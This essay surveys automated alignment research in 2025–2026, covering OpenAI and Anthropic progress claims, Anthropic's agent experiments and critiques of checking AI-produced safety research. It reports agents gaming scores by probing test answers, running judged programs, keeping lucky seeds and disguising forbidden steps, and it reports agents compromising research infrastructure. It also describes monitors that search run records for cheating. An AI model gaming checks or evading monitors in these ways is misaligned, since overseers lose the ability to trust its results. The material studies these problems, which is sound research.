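OpenAI returned to automated research with the broader goal of building a system that would work on AI in general, including alignment. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

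On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

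That seems a reasonable description of an intern. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On Leike's 2023 schedule, a far more independent system would have been nearly finished by then, and the alignment problem would be solved by mid-2027. OpenAI's new target for an automated researcher is about nine months later.

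OpenAI's models showed useful and dangerous abilities at about the same time. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI announced the research intern a month later. Astra's share of the chips OpenAI was tracking fell by 59% in the week after the restriction, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. A pause like Finnveden's would therefore need a rule for how the freed chips are used, or they may go to other capabilities research.

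OpenAI gives no separate figure for alignment research. It sorts the agents' work by stage, such as writing code or analysing results, and doesn't distinguish work on safety from work on capabilities. It hopes automated research will help solve alignment, but writes that it "cannot assume" progress on alignment and safety will keep pace.

Later in September, Anthropic published its own estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each one was. "Led"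 means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised, and Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

These are an AI model's ratings of its own role, and the 26% covers AI research and development as a whole. Claude could be leading much more than a quarter of capabilities work and much less of alignment work, or the reverse. Anthropic also published how it divided its computing power for one week in July, but warned that this was a poor measure of its safety effort because safety research usually needs less hardware than training a leading model.

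AI can also do a large share of tasks without making research much faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. That is well short of the threefold speed-up Finnveden used as his threshold, and Anthropic's statement also refers to AI research in general.

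Some forecasters expect much more automation soon. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates only slightly earlier.

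That milestone concerns software engineering, not alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* criticises earlier forecasts, including one of the project's, for treating all AI research as a single category. If AI reaches the milestone by mid-2028 and alignment is among the last kinds of AI research to speed up, there may be little time to use AI's help with it.

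Anthropic has moved closer to Finnveden's view that the time for alignment research has to come from slowing AI development. In 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", partly so that alignment research could keep up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of development.

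## Whether automated alignment research can be checked

More time for alignment research is useful only if people can tell good research from bad. A lie-detection test, for instance, might do well in experiments and then fail on more capable models. If nobody notices, a developer may trust a dangerous model because it passed the test. A larger AI workforce would produce more good methods, but also more bad ones that look good.

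Finnveden says little in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* about whether people can check that research. His argument depends on developers recognising progress on parts of the alignment problem. The methods he mentions, such as imitating productive researchers, debate and extensive human checking, all rely on human judgement. He comes closest to the problem in a footnote about a person judging a debate over code in a language that AI systems invented, but his concern there is that supervisors might be too slow or too few. The person might also decide quickly but wrongly, which is worse because nobody would know there was anything to fix.

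### Judging research and doing it

Leike was more confident. He told Filan that evaluating alignment research is "fundamentally easier" than doing it, since readers can often see that a paper has a clever idea and good experiments even if they couldn't have written it. He bases his hopes for scalable oversight on this difference. An AI assistant that only helps people judge work has an easier job than the system that produces it, so it should be easier to align. People could use the assistant to supervise a stronger system on harder tasks, then repeat the process.

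Leike conceded that experts disagree about which alignment research is promising, and took this as a sign that the field is young and the problem hard. The disagreement is also some evidence against his claim. Carlsmith points out that if the aim is to match the research of the top human experts, someone has to say who those experts are. He adds that people judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe the colleague is trying to get it right. They may not have good reason to believe this of an AI system, so they would have to rely more on the work itself.

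Filan objected that an AI critic might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. If people reward it for pointing out what look to them like problems, they and the critic could get steadily better at finding apparent problems while missing real ones. Leike agreed that this was a central question for scalable oversight, and he thought that experiments could measure how often it happens.

He proposed planting a subtle flaw in a copy of a good piece of work. A person sees one of the two versions, chosen at random, and says whether it has a flaw. Researchers can measure whether AI help is useful by comparing people who have it with people who don't. They can also train the model to tell the sound version from the flawed one, which shows what it can detect, and check how often it mentions the flaw when someone asks for a critique. If it can detect 90% of the flaws but mentions only half,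 it is leaving out many problems it could have reported.

The test works even when nobody knows the perfect answer, but someone still has to know that the altered version is worse. Filan pressed Leike on this, and Leike said people could check the reason for each flaw, and withdrew the phrase "ground truth". Planted flaws are therefore a good test of whether reviewers catch kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of, but a weaker one of whether they would catch a mistake that the whole field is making.

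### Research that experiments can settle

Carlsmith thinks some alignment research will be much easier to check than the rest. In empirical work, researchers run experiments and can test the predictions of their explanations with further experiments. Formal proof can settle some mathematical questions. Conceptual research covers questions that neither experiments nor proof can settle by the time somebody has to rely on the answers, so people can only think and argue about them. Carlsmith's examples include identifying new threats, developing overall safety strategies and criticising alignment methods that nobody can yet test.

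Plenty of empirical research needs deep thought too. Carlsmith explained in a comment that he calls research conceptual when researchers lack tools for evaluating it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual in this sense, although it changed basic concepts, because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical work than conceptual work because the experimental sciences have a good record of reaching agreement, whereas philosophers and political thinkers have a much weaker one. AI researchers also have unusually good access to what they study. They can run a model as often as they like and examine its internal workings, and unlike biologists, they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Carlsmith suspects that empirical work might be enough to build a good automated alignment researcher, and that large amounts of it could then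 improve how people evaluate conceptual research. For instance, AI systems could plant errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of help allow people to find them.

But Finnveden accepts that deciding whether that first automated researcher is safe to use would itself be partly conceptual, because someone must combine very different kinds of evidence into one judgement. A mistake here could also do far more harm than one in capabilities research, where researchers can usually try again after a failed training run.

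### Nine agents and a single score

In 2026, Anthropic tested nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, on an alignment problem with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote.

The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. A weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and researchers look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 80% after training on correct labels, then reaching 75% with the weak model's labels gives a score of 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

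In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared code and findings. Without the different suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result.

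If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people who ran as many experiments could have done better than the agents. Even if that is true, being able to run so many experiments in five days is a large part of what automation offers.

The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human-tuned result for code. The second method Anthropic tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the result is weak evidence about the best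 one. They suspect they set up the Sonnet 4 test poorly, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

Several agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the weak model altogether.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each one and how often that model was right.
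- Some tried many random starting points for training and kept the luckiest.
- Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the authors tried to block them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The authors had also set aside questions that were harder or from different sources, a common way to expose shortcuts, but some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too.

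The experiment gives Leike's claim some support, because the researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if developers reward only the final score, since agents would then get no reward for keeping their ideas understandable. Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

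### Ten known failures

Four months later, Anthropic published an experiment with more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could try any training method that took about half an hour on one chip, but they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

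The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. They scored each of the agents' methods by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged across the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

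Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark, so the results depended heavily on people having chosen several good ones.

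In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In a later, more careful version, they dropped that phrase and took "reliably" out of the title. People choose the benchmarks, after all, and AI models do some of the grading.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these failures each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents received a score after every attempt and could improve on it, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored. This mattered a lot, because an idea that damaged the model's other abilities scored zero and the researcher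 could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of many usually overstates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the top score would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct contest. For deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for human researchers, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. It also reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which implies that one person closed more than 60% of the gap on the first attempt.

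The difference in cost is less doubtful. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips it used for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At the human rate, the 800 hours of agent work in the April experiment would have cost $120,000 in pay alone.

A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the records of all 1,601 runs for cheating, and the researchers excluded 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 had reached the top three for its failure. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor might overlook the same things as the agents, which run on the same model. Because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, Anthropic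 is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases.

Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to Finnveden's idea of weaker models helping to align stronger ones. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising directly for its Petri score, so Petri no longer provided an independent check.

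### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Between the two experiments, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that this approach could fail even if none of the agents was scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They are concerned about the final product of the research, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. If the estimate looks good enough, the developer puts that model to work, and it helps assess the one after it.

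They use Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and a safety assessment includes at least two of these. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. One hard task is judging how much they can learn about the real danger from each result, and another is combining the results.

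Combining results is difficult because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Ten more tests with the same flaw would hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if each paper is right given that theory, the overall assessment could be badly wrong.

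Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to check than human research, although human researchers share assumptions too. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make related errors, and the volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. AI may also make mistakes that a person would hardly think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Eventually the arguments for a method might be too difficult for people to follow.

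Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. That seems right for models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. With today's models, as they accept, misalignment is often easy to catch, so developers still have some chance to learn from their errors.

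The April experiment supports their point about training for a score. On a task with known right answers, the agents found weaknesses in the scoring that its designers had missed. In August, several benchmarks, hidden tests and a monitor seem to have kept the problem small, which is encouraging for research on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say they chose such failures partly because research on them is safer to automate, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

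Neither experiment asked agents to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing, or to turn a large body of evidence into an estimate of a model's safety. The argument about correlated evidence is therefore untested. The claim that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research is also untested, though it would be fairly easy to study.

Anthropic suggests that if agents found a way for weak models to supervise strong ones across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks. The uneven results on coding and on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents had not found such a method by April. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that if nobody can judge performance on a task, there is no direct way to measure whether a skill has carried over to it. Debate and similar methods could help by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing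 versions have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned. The April agents did empirical research, and the August agents mostly did direct alignment work. In both experiments, people decided what to aim for and how to measure it, which he counts as conceptual research.

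Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would test the harder part. One would give agents the notes and code from a research project that finished after their training cutoff, and check whether they reach the human team's result. In another, an AI system would hide errors in a collection of papers, and a separate team would try to find them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model, then asking physicists from other fields to use it to rediscover them. These experiments need problems that experts have already solved, so they would test how well people can judge work beyond their own expertise, but not work that is beyond all human experts.
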